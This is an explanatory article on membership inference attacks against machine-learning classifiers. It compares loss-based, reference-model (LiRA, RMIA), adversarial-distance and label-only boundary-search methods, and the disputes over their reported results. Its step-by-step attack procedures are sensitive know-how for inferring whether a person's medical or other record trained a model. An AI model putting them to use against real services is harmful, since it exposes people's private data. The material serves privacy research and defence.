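# Membership inference from a model's behaviour near a data point

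## What membership inference and adversarial examples are

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. Most such attacks examine the model's output on the record itself. A smaller group examines the model's behaviour around the record, measuring how far the input must move before the prediction changes and how the model's error varies along the way. These attacks use methods from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually very slightly, to make a model change its prediction.

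A hospital might train a classifier on chest X-rays and let outside users submit an image and get a prediction, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. Someone who has a copy of one patient's X-ray can submit it. Models tend to be slightly more confident on their training records than on new ones, so a very confident prediction is some evidence that this patient's X-ray was in the training data.

Whether revealing membership does harm depends on who else is in the training data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point out that membership may reveal nothing sensitive if the data came from the general population. They contrast this with a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in that model's training data had cancer, so membership reveals a person's diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati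 and colleagues (2016) gave much the same example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which brought these attacks to machine learning.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) stresses that the attacker must already hold data on the person, which is one objection to treating every successful attack as a privacy breach. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) raise another in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. They argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, someone outside the data may share the details the attacker knows, so the patient can plausibly deny being the person in the data. If the data do cover everyone, membership is already known. This argument is strong when the attacker knows only an age and a postcode, but much weaker when the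 attacker has an X-ray, which belongs to one person.

### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives its version as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population.
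3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, and may query the model and draw further records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

Random guessing is right half the time. In practice, an attack computes a score for the record and labels it a member if the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, the attack labels fewer records as members and, if the score is informative, a smaller share of those labels are wrong.

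An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters. One with score-based access sees only the output probabilities, as in the X-ray example, and one with label-only access sees only the predicted class. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) report in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that white-box access sometimes brings only marginal gains, because the model's final loss on a record is the strongest single predictor of membership.

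### Loss, and the attack that uses nothing else

A classifier takes an input, such as a grid of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Attackers define its confidence on a record as the probability p that it gives to the correct class. Its loss on the record is −log p, so a confidence of 0.78 gives a loss of 0.25, and a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small on the training records.

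In the loss attack, the attacker calls a record a member if its loss is low enough. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, tied the success of such attacks to overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. They measured success by the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members. For example, suppose a model classifies all its training images and 92% of new ones correctly, and the attacker calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attacker then identifies every member but also mistakes 92% of non-members for members. The advantage is 0.08, which equals the gap in accuracy, and the attacker wins 54% of the games. Yeom and colleagues also showed that overfitting is not necessary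 for an attack to succeed, by constructing a training procedure that leaks membership through secret queries while the model generalises almost as well as before.

### Why a good average can hide a useless attack

The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Varying the attack's threshold traces a curve of these two rates. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that are of little use to an attacker because they label half of the non-members as members.

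Two hypothetical attacks show the problem. Each is tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members and is allowed to label at most ten non-members as members, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Scores it gives | AUC | Members found | Share of accusations that are right if one record in ten is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Low for half of the non-members, random for everyone else | 0.75 | 20 (0.2%) | 18% |
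| Narrow | High for 5% of the members, random for everyone else | 0.525 | about 510 (5.1%) | 85% |

The broad attack ranks all the members in random order among 5,000 non-members, so a threshold that accepts ten of the non-members also accepts about 0.2% of the members. The broad attack has a much higher AUC, but it is almost useless for identifying members. The last column matters because real training sets are usually a small part of the population. If members make up a share π of the population, the proportion of accusations that are correct is π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

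The loss attack is a milder case of the broad attack. Carlini and colleagues ran it in 2021 on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and it was right 60% of the time. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez found the same pattern in 2026. An attack with a single threshold for all records had an AUC of 0.60 but identified 0.097% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, no better than chance, while an attack with an AUC of 0.56 identified 3.3% at the same rate. Researchers therefore now report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate beside the AUC or instead of it.

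Even that measure is an average over records. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each of seven medical datasets, each on a random half of the patients, and computed a separate AUC for each record. This is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. They scored each patient by the highest AUC among that patient's records. With small networks the ordinary AUC stayed close to guessing, although a few patients were highly vulnerable. With a larger, pre-trained network on skin photographs, about one patient in ten scored 0.95 or more. Taking the highest score inflates the result somewhat. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which applies the same method to chest X-ray models, includes a check in which membership is random, and one patient in a hundred still scored above about 0.61, though this is far below 0.95.

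### Attacks that compare with reference models

A loss of 0.01 is weak evidence by itself that an image was in the training data, because any competent model classifies some easy images with near certainty whether or not it was trained on them. The loss attack cannot account for these differences in difficulty. The attacker therefore trains reference models, also called shadow models, on similar data for comparison, and knows which records were used to train each one.

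The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests each record separately. The attacker trains, say, 128 models with the record in their data and 128 without it. Each model's confidence p on the record is converted to log(p/(1−p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it, then divides the height of the first curve at the target model's value by the height of the second. Suppose that for a certain X-ray the first group averages 5 on this scale and the second averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A target confidence of 0.99 converts to 4.6, which is about 27 times as likely under the first curve. For an easy X-ray on which both groups average 5 with the same spread, a confidence of 0.99 is no evidence either way. An offline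 variant uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker can train in advance, and measures how unusually high the target's confidence is compared with theirs.

In the 2021 experiments, LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss attack found practically none. Jebreel and Sánchez later repeated the test and found 10.3% on a comparable model, 2.7% after stronger measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when the model had also been pre-trained on a large image collection. An outside attacker must also set the threshold without knowing which records the target was trained on. When Jebreel and Sánchez imposed this condition on the last model and assumed that one record in ten was a member, on average only 71% of the records the attack identified as members had been in the training data.

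LiRA also takes a lot of compute. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full run on CIFAR-10 takes about six days on one modern graphics processor. The paper's attack trains a few models to copy the target's outputs, and it outperformed earlier attacks with under 5% of the compute.

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which saves effort in a different way. The attacker divides the target model's confidence on the candidate record by the reference models' average confidence on it, then computes the same ratio for many random records from the population. The candidate's membership score is the share of these random records for which the candidate's ratio is at least a chosen factor times the random record's ratio. If that factor is 1, a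 score threshold of 0.99 misclassifies about 1% of non-members as members.

In 2023, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 with a single reference model, compared with 0.53 for LiRA. With 254 reference models the two were almost level, at 0.723 and 0.720. Later work has used RMIA when resources are limited. For example, Knolle and colleagues used it with one ready-made reference model to attack two public chest X-ray models, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these figures are hard to compare with those from the usual tests. When the attacker has more than 128 reference models, Jebreel and Sánchez still rank LiRA first.

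### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

All these scores come from the model's output at the record, or at most at a few shifted and mirrored copies of it. Describing the model's behaviour around the record requires more terms. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class switches. An adversarial example lies just across that boundary from an ordinary input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name and showed that imperceptible changes to test images could change a network's predictions at will.

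Whether a perturbation is small depends on how its size is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses several measures, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If a two-pixel image changes from (0.50, 0.20) to (0.53, 0.16), the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04). Its ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04.

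Suppose a classifier computes 3 times the first pixel minus 4 times the second, and switches class when the result reaches 0.95. The original image gives 0.70 and the altered one exactly 0.95, so the altered image is on the boundary. No perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 norm reaches the boundary. Raising the first pixel by 0.036 and lowering the second by the same amount also switches the class, and this perturbation has a smaller ℓ∞ norm. The nearest point on the boundary, and the distance to it, therefore depend on the norm.

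The same arithmetic explains why adversarial examples are so easy to find in large images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that if each of n pixel values moves by ε in the direction that raises a linear classifier's output, the output shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. In the two-pixel case that is 0.036 × 3.5 × 2, or 0.25. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with the same average weight, changing each by about 0.00002 would produce the same shift. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for this to apply. They changed a large image classifier's prediction by moving every pixel value by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Twelve years of defences have not removed the problem, and a 2026 paper on the standard type of image network is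 titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

### The conjecture

Training lowers the loss at the training records, called members. A network's output varies continuously with its input, so a lower loss at one point usually means a lower loss at nearby points. Attacks that examine the model's behaviour around a record rely on the conjecture that the loss may stay low further out from a member than from a non-member, and that the decision boundary may be further away. If so, the adversarial distance, which is the norm of the perturbation that an adversarial attack finds, could serve as a membership score.

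The trace could also be a narrow dip with steep sides, left where a network bends sharply to fit one odd record. An ordinary network has adversarial examples close to both members and non-members, so any difference between them is one of degree, and the difficulty of the record might explain that difference just as well as its membership. The conjecture also matters for machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen records had not been in its training data. An unlearning method might correct the model's output at a forgotten record but leave the surface around it unchanged.

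## The smallest perturbation that changes a prediction

The minimal perturbation norm is the exact distance from a record to the decision boundary. For an input x with correct label y, it is the norm ‖v‖ of the smallest perturbation v that makes the model assign x + v to a class other than y. If the model already misclassifies x, the minimal norm is zero.

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation. For a neural network, an attacker has to search for it, and the search usually finds a larger one. Researchers who used different searches on the same networks reached opposite conclusions about whether members lie farther from the boundary.

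### Margin divided by slope

Consider a classifier with two classes that computes a single number, the logit f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value. It predicts the first class when the logit is positive, with a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). To reach the boundary, a perturbation v must bring the logit to zero, so w·v = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·v| is at most ‖w‖₂‖v‖₂, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ can reach the boundary. The perturbation v = −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂² has exactly that length and does reach it. The minimal perturbation norm is therefore

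|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

The numerator is the margin, or how far the logit is from zero, and the denominator is the slope, or how much the logit can change per unit of movement. Suppose two models both give a record a logit of 2, a confidence of 88%. If their weight norms are 5 and 10, the boundary is 0.4 away in the first model and 0.2 away in the second, although the record's loss is the same in both.

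For the ℓ∞ norm, the same argument gives a denominator equal to the sum of the absolute weights. For the earlier two-pixel classifier, with weights 3 and −4, we therefore divide the gap of 0.25 by 7 instead of 5.

Within one linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so distance ranks the records of a class exactly as confidence does. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about logistic regression and proposes that it roughly holds for deep networks, which behave almost linearly close to the data. An attacker who sees only predicted labels can then estimate the distance and use it in place of the hidden confidence. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute the confidence directly, so the distance adds information only if the slope differs between records.

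In a neural network the slope differs between points, which can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose a member and a non-member both have a margin of 4, but the slope is 8 around the member and 16 around the non-member. Their losses are equal, but their distances (margin divided by slope) are 0.5 and 0.25, so only the distance separates the two records. Now suppose that training raised a member's margin to 6 by making the surface steep there, with a slope of 20, while a non-member has a margin of 2 and a slope of 5. The member has the lower loss, so a loss attack would choose correctly, but the distances are 0.3 for the member and 0.4 for the non-member, so a distance attack would choose the wrong record.

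With more than two classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each rival class. Close to x, the distance to a rival's boundary is roughly the gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, divided by the slope of that gap. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction leads to the rival for which this ratio is smallest. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a slope of 10, and a third class trails by 3 with a slope of 30, the third class has the nearer boundary, at 0.1 instead of 0.2.

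### The adversarial-distance attack of 2022

Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, turned this idea into a white-box attack. Training lowers the loss on members, and the usual search for an adversarial example changes the input to raise the same loss. They therefore expected the search to need a larger perturbation for a member than for a non-member.

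1. The attacker takes the candidate image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and its correct label. If the model already misclassifies the image, the perturbation is zero.
2. Otherwise the attacker runs Auto-PGD, an automatic version of projected gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into a permitted region. Auto-PGD adapts the size of its steps as it goes, so the attacker has nothing to tune.
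3. The score is the norm of the difference between the final image and the original. Del Grosso and colleagues call it the adversarial distance, and their main results use the ℓ∞ norm.
4. The attacker calls the image a member if the score reaches a threshold τ.

The perturbation need not be invisible, so Del Grosso and colleagues let it grow as large as the range of pixel values allows.

The attack's main advertised advantage was that it needs no training data or reference models, but it does need a threshold τ. The published accuracies use either the threshold that turned out best or one fitted to images of known membership. A real attacker would have to choose τ another way, for example by tuning it on a reference model, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues did for their own distance score.

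Del Grosso and colleagues attacked four public networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The networks were AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow design, and the deeper ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet. They drew 10,000 members at random from the 50,000 training images, used all 10,000 test images as non-members, and repeated the draw 20 times. The table gives the AUCs. Its last row is for a rival attack that uses the outputs of the network's last two layers and must first be trained on images whose membership the attacker already knows.

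| Score | AlexNet | ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance, ℓ∞ | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.828 |
| Adversarial distance, ℓ2 | 0.769 | 0.709 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Adversarial distance, ℓ1 | 0.737 | 0.649 | 0.710 | 0.594 |
| Loss | 0.767 | 0.587 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| Last-layer outputs, with known members | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.936 | 0.992 |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance scored higher than the loss on every network, by as much as 0.26 on ResNet. It also scored higher than the last-layer attack on AlexNet, where that attack did badly, but lower on the other three networks. An AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar gap, with 0.778 for the distance and 0.570 for the loss.

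The attack's advantage over the loss depends on the choice of norm. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance identified members far better than the loss only on ResNet. It was about level with the loss on AlexNet and ResNeXt, and worse on DenseNet. If members simply lay farther from the boundary, one would expect the advantage to appear in more than one norm.

### What the misclassified images contribute

The ROC curve, which plots true positive rate against false positive rate, has a jump when the adversarial distance is the membership score. Del Grosso and colleagues attribute the jump to the large group of images that the network misclassifies, which all have a score of zero. Most of these images are non-members. Because their scores are equal, a threshold can't reject only some of them, and one just above zero rejects them all.

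At that threshold, the attack is the same as labelling every correctly classified image a member, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues call the gap attack. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) lists training and test accuracies for three of the same public networks. AlexNet correctly classified 92.5% of its training images but 43.9% of the test images, so an attack with a threshold just above zero labels 92.5% of members and 43.9% of non-members as members.

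If every misclassified image scores zero, we can use these accuracies to calculate how much of the AUC comes from misclassification. For AlexNet, we draw a random member and a random non-member.

- In 51.9% of pairs the network classifies only the member correctly, so the member has the higher score.
- In 4.2% it misclassifies both, which is a tie and counts as half.
- In 3.3% it classifies only the non-member correctly, so the member has the lower score.
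- In the remaining 40.6% it classifies both correctly, and only here does the size of the perturbation decide.

For the total AUC to be 0.844, the AUC among the correctly classified images must then be about 0.75. The same calculation for the other two networks gives the last column below.

| Network | Correct on members | Correct on non-members | AUC of the gap attack | AUC of the ℓ∞ distance | Implied AUC among correctly classified images |
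|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.5% | 43.9% | 0.743 | 0.844 | 0.75 |
| ResNet | 95.8% | 74.1% | 0.608 | 0.845 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet | 99.98% | 82.8% | 0.586 | 0.828 | 0.79 |

So misclassification accounts for most of the result on AlexNet but much less on the other two networks. Even among correctly classified images, the size of the Auto-PGD perturbation seemed to distinguish members from non-members quite well.

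### The dispute with Rezaei and Liu

Rezaei and Liu had looked for this signal on AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet models from the same public collection and found nothing, even though they gave the attacker extensive access, including the parameters and the membership status of up to 80% of the images. Their search moves the image along the gradient of the loss, in steps of fixed ℓ2 length, until the predicted class changes. A binary search between the last two points then finds a point where the model is almost equally confident in the two classes. The score is the ℓ2 distance from that point to the original image.

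They kept correctly classified and misclassified images apart, so the zero scores that produce the jump don't affect their results. For ResNet on CIFAR-100, correctly classified members had an average distance of 52.6 and correctly classified non-members 53.3, with a standard deviation of about 16 in both groups. The averages were 52.8 and 53.3 for DenseNet, and 53.6 and 54.3 for AlexNet. Members were, if anything, slightly closer to the boundary. A classifier trained to tell members from non-members by this distance was right between 49% and 51% of the time on these three networks.

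Del Grosso and colleagues responded by repeating some of Rezaei and Liu's experiments, and they got different results. They also argued that the two scores measure different things. Theirs measures how large a perturbation must be to produce an image that the model misclassifies with very high confidence, and it is not meant as an estimate of the distance to the boundary.

The second answer is fair, but if the adversarial distance is not a distance to the boundary, its success in membership inference is not evidence that the boundary lies farther from members than from non-members.

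Rezaei and Liu's measurement also has problems. They concede that computing the exact distance is expensive for high-dimensional data, that they only approximate it, and that a more accurate method might reveal more. Their averages also give reason to doubt the approximation. On CIFAR-10, the average distance for correctly classified members was 51.6 for AlexNet, 51.3 for ResNet and 51.4 for DenseNet, with standard deviations of 15.2, 15.2 and 15.3. Networks this different are unlikely to have boundaries at almost the same distance from the images. The numbers may well reflect the images or the step size of the search more than the networks, so a null result from this measurement is weak evidence about the true distance.

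The two papers also differed on what counts as success. Rezaei and Liu's main complaint was that published attacks wrongly label too many non-members as members. They showed that the precision of one attack based on confidence and similar signals fell from 87% to 21% when they changed the mix of test records from five members per non-member to five non-members per member. In reply, Del Grosso and colleagues reported false positive rates of 20% to 33%, depending on the network, and balanced accuracies (the average of the success rates on members and on non-members) of 83% to 89%. For ResNet, these figures imply that the attack identified 94% of members but also labelled 23% of non-members as members. If one record in ten is a member, its precision is only about 31%. Their paper gives no true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or below.

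### How far Auto-PGD overshoots

Auto-PGD maximises the loss inside a region, but its objective doesn't reward short perturbations. When the region includes every possible image, the search can run far past the decision boundary. Another attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the shortest perturbation. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current point, estimates the distance to the boundary as margin divided by slope, and moves towards the estimated boundary while staying close to the original image. After crossing the boundary, it steps back towards the original and tries again.

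Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, compared FAB with AutoAttack, the package that contains Auto-PGD. They added increasing fractions of the perturbation each search had found to the original image and recorded how often a ResNet still predicted the correct class. If a perturbation ends at the boundary, 90% of it should leave the prediction unchanged. The ResNet misclassified images more often with partial perturbations from AutoAttack than with those from FAB, so AutoAttack had overshot the boundary by more.

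With FAB, the score comes much closer to the minimal perturbation norm, and most of the signal disappears. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, Jalalzai and colleagues got an AUC of 0.54 from the adversarial distance. Their attack, which measures how confidence changes along the path to the adversarial example, reached 0.59. Rezaei and Liu report accuracies of 99.4% on training images and 93.9% on test images for the CIFAR-10 ResNet from the same collection, which gives the gap attack an AUC of 0.53. On that network, the better distance estimate added almost nothing to knowing whether the prediction was correct. This result comes from one network on an easier dataset, so it does not directly contradict the CIFAR-100 results, but it is the closest published test of the original conjecture on networks of this kind.

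### Padding and pre-trained weights

Jalalzai and colleagues then changed two other parts of the 2022 experiment. Their account has some credibility because Hamid Jalalzai was a lead author of both papers.

The first part was the preparation of the images. Training programs for CIFAR commonly add a black border to each image and cut out a window of the original size at a random position, so that the network sees slightly shifted copies. In the set-up that Jalalzai and colleagues reused from the earlier paper, the members still had this padding during the attack, but the non-members, which were test images, did not. After comparing the ROC curves with and without padding, they concluded that padding and other preprocessing of the training images may favour the attacker, especially when the adversarial search makes large changes to a padded image. An attacker with an ordinary, unpadded copy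 of someone's photograph would not have this advantage.

They used FAB for this comparison, so it does not show how much padding contributed to the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.89 that Auto-PGD produced. Padding may well have contributed a lot. With a border of four pixels, 80 of the 81 possible windows include some of the border. The border pixels are black, with a value of 0, so a search that can change the image freely can raise them by 1, the largest change possible. In an image whose values run from 0.1 to 0.9, no pixel can change by more than 0.9. Padded images would therefore tend to get larger ℓ∞ scores whatever the network had learned about them.

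Two features of the 2022 results fit this explanation. First, nearly all the correctly classified members scored above the best threshold, while most of the correctly classified non-members scored below it. On ResNet, the network classified 96% of members correctly and the attack accepted 94% of them. The network classified 74% of non-members correctly, but the attack accepted only 23%. A real distance to the boundary ought to vary more among the members, since some of them are hard images. Second, the advantage mostly vanishes in the ℓ2 norm, where a large change to one pixel counts for little. The explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and running Auto-PGD on unpadded members would settle it.

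Second, Jalalzai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's weights with independently trained weights from another collection, PytorchCV. The ROC curves changed, and they concluded that the choice of pre-trained weights affects how well such attacks work.

The 2022 ℓ∞ AUCs for the four CIFAR-100 networks have standard deviations below 0.002, but those deviations come from drawing different images 20 times while attacking the same networks, so they leave out variation between training runs. Del Grosso and colleagues list this as a limitation. Rezaei and Liu write that, as far as they knew, the CIFAR networks in the first collection were trained without early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits further. When they trained their own networks with early stopping, membership inference became harder.

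### Later tests

*LeakBoost* (February 2026) includes the most direct replication of the 2022 attack, as one of four baselines for a new method. Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues trained four kinds of network from scratch, each on half of the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training images, and stopped training when accuracy on held-out images had not improved for 20 passes through the data. They found that the ℓ∞ score was often stuck at 0 or 1, which made it useless for drawing a ROC curve, so they switched to the ℓ2 norm. Many scores of 1 are to be expected from a search that changes some pixels as far as they will go.

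Their CIFAR-100 results are not far from the ℓ2 results of 2022, given that the networks and training data differed.

| Network | ℓ2 distance, Del Grosso and colleagues | ℓ2 distance, Kravchik Taub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.769 | 0.669 |
| ResNet | 0.709 | 0.677 |
| DenseNet | 0.680 | 0.635 |

On a small vision transformer, the AUC was 0.50 on both datasets, which is no better than guessing. The other three networks gave AUCs of 0.55 to 0.57 on CIFAR-10. In most cases, the distance did about as well as the other white-box baselines.

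At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 0.95% and 1.5% of members across all eight combinations of network and dataset, while guessing would find 1%. The jump in the ROC curve helps explain how the attack can have an AUC of 0.67 and still do so poorly here. Misclassified images rank at the very bottom, so they help an attacker rule records out but not find members at a low false positive rate. Success at that low rate depends on the images with the largest distances, which are mostly easy ones, and for these images the score has the same weakness as the loss attack.

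Distance scores have done much better against heavily overfitted models. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) studied services that return an explanation with each prediction. One common type, the counterfactual explanation, is an altered copy of the record that receives a different prediction. The distance between the record and this copy serves as the membership score. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records with 600 features, the best explanation method gave an AUC of 0.976. On Adult, a set of census records with 14 features, the same method gave 0.491, and the other two gave 0.494 and 0.521. The Adult model had no gap between training and test accuracy.

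The search method again made a large difference. On Texas-100, a set of hospital records, three ways of generating the altered copy from the same model gave AUCs of 0.676, 0.798 and 0.881. The method with the highest AUC failed to find a copy for 21.6% of members and 4.1% of non-members. This fits the idea that members lie farther from the boundary, since the method searches outwards and stops after a certain distance. However, Hamdache and colleagues warn that members are not always the farther group, so their attacker uses about 30 records of known membership to learn which group is farther as well as the threshold. They do not report true positive rates at low false positive rates.

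Others doubt that distance works well as a score. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) observes that members and non-members often lie at similar distances from the boundary, and uses the number of steps in the adversarial search as the score instead. Measurements of the distance can also be unstable. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) found that a common search that uses only predicted labels missed the shortest distance for more than half of the images. The conjecture holds up best for records right next to the boundary. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that these are more likely to be non-members, and explains that training pushes the records it uses away from the boundary, while a hard new record can land anywhere.

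## Measuring the distance when only labels are visible

An attacker can measure an X-ray's distance from the decision boundary even when the model returns only labels. The hospital in the X-ray example could stop publishing probabilities, to prevent attacks that use them, and return only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The label would still switch at the decision boundary, so anyone who can submit altered copies of an X-ray can find out how much they must alter it before the label changes.

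Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) and Li and Zhang (2020, *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*) independently used this distance to infer membership. Both groups tested their attacks against MemGuard, a defence that distorts the published probabilities but never changes the predicted class. On one of Li and Zhang's CIFAR-10 models, MemGuard cut the AUC of an attack on the probabilities from 0.87 to 0.52. Their label-only attack had an AUC of 0.87 with or without the defence.

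### What a single label reveals

The gap attack, which calls every correctly classified record a member, needs one query and no search. But if the model classifies every candidate correctly, the attack calls all of them members and is right only half the time.

The gap attack also has no threshold to raise, so the attacker cannot adjust it to misidentify fewer non-members as members. Any label-only attack that improves on this must query the model on inputs other than the record itself.

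### Searching for the boundary

Both groups relied mainly on HopSkipJump, a search for adversarial examples that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019. It needs only predicted labels.

1. The attacker finds any image that the model puts in a different class, for example by adding random noise to the record until the label changes.
2. The attacker bisects the line between this image and the record. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate a crossing of the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
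3. At the crossing, the attacker submits many copies with small random changes and notes the label of each. The average of the changes that lead into the other class, minus the average of those that lead back, approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
4. The attacker steps from the crossing in that direction, further into the other class, and bisects back towards the record. The new crossing is usually closer.
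5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the query budget runs out. The score is the distance from the record to the last crossing, or zero if the model misclassified the record to begin with.

The two-pixel classifier from the introduction shows how the search converges. The record is at (0.50, 0.20) and the boundary is 0.05 away. If the search starts from (0.90, 0.10), the first bisection finds a crossing 0.064 from the record. Suppose the attacker estimates the perpendicular direction perfectly and takes a step of the same length in that direction. The next crossing is 0.053 away, and the one after that is 0.051 away. With real images, step 3 uses most of the queries, because a few random changes to thousands of pixel values give only a rough estimate of the right direction.

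### The results of 2020

Li and Zhang trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of traffic signs and photographs of 19 people. For each dataset they trained six models on progressively less data, so that each overfitted more than the last. They limited HopSkipJump to 15,000 queries per record. On a CIFAR-10 model with 2,000 training images, the ℓ2 distance gave an AUC of 0.896 and the ℓ∞ distance 0.903.

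The largest difference came from a CIFAR-10 model that few people would deploy, since it was trained on only 100 images. Members were on average 1.08 from the boundary and non-members 0.11. Part of the difference comes from misclassified images, which are assigned a distance of zero. The gap attack had an AUC of 0.815 on this model, so if the model classified all its training images correctly, it misclassified about 63% of non-members. The correctly classified non-members then had an average distance of about 0.30, which is still far below 1.08.

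Li and Zhang found that the AUC stopped improving after about 2,500 queries. They also argued that limiting queries would be a poor defence, because 131 queries already gave an AUC of 0.823 on the 100-image model. But the gap attack reached 0.815 with a single query, so the search added only 0.008 at 131 queries.

They looked for other evidence that members lie farther from the decision boundary by estimating a certified radius for each image. Within this distance, a smoothed version of the classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, provably keeps its prediction. The average radius was larger for members in 23 of 24 models, though often only slightly. For the CIFAR-10 model with 3,000 training images, it was 0.139 for members and 0.120 for non-members. Misclassified images have no certified radius and normally count as zero, so the accuracy gap probably accounts for some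 of this difference too.

An attacker without reference data still has to choose a threshold. Li and Zhang proposed generating images of random pixels, which are certainly non-members, and running the same search on them. The attacker then sets the threshold at a percentile of the resulting distances. On Li and Zhang's most overfitted models, percentiles from about the 30th to the 80th worked similarly well.

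In their second method, the transfer attack, the attacker collects images similar to the training data (46,000 for CIFAR-10), has the target model label them, and trains a copy on those labels instead of searching for the boundary. The membership score is the record's loss on the copy. The copy is not trained on the members or the non-members, so any difference between them must come from the target's labels for other images. The attack reached an AUC of 0.94 on the model trained on 100 images. On a model trained on 1,500 images it reached only 0.75, compared with 0.87 for the boundary search and 0.705 for the gap attack.

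Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared label-only attacks with an attack that uses the full list of probabilities. The table gives each attack's share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members. The label-only attacks used boundary distance for the two image datasets and robustness to random noise for the four tabular datasets of personal or consumer records.

| Data | Gap attack | Attack on probabilities | Label-only attack |
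|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Purchase-100 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas-100 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Hiding the probabilities reduced the attack's success by at most about four percentage points. But the gap attack alone achieved most of the label-only attack's success on CIFAR-100 and all of it on Adult. Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately used small training sets and heavily overfitted models because they wanted to show that an attack can succeed with labels alone wherever it can succeed with probabilities.

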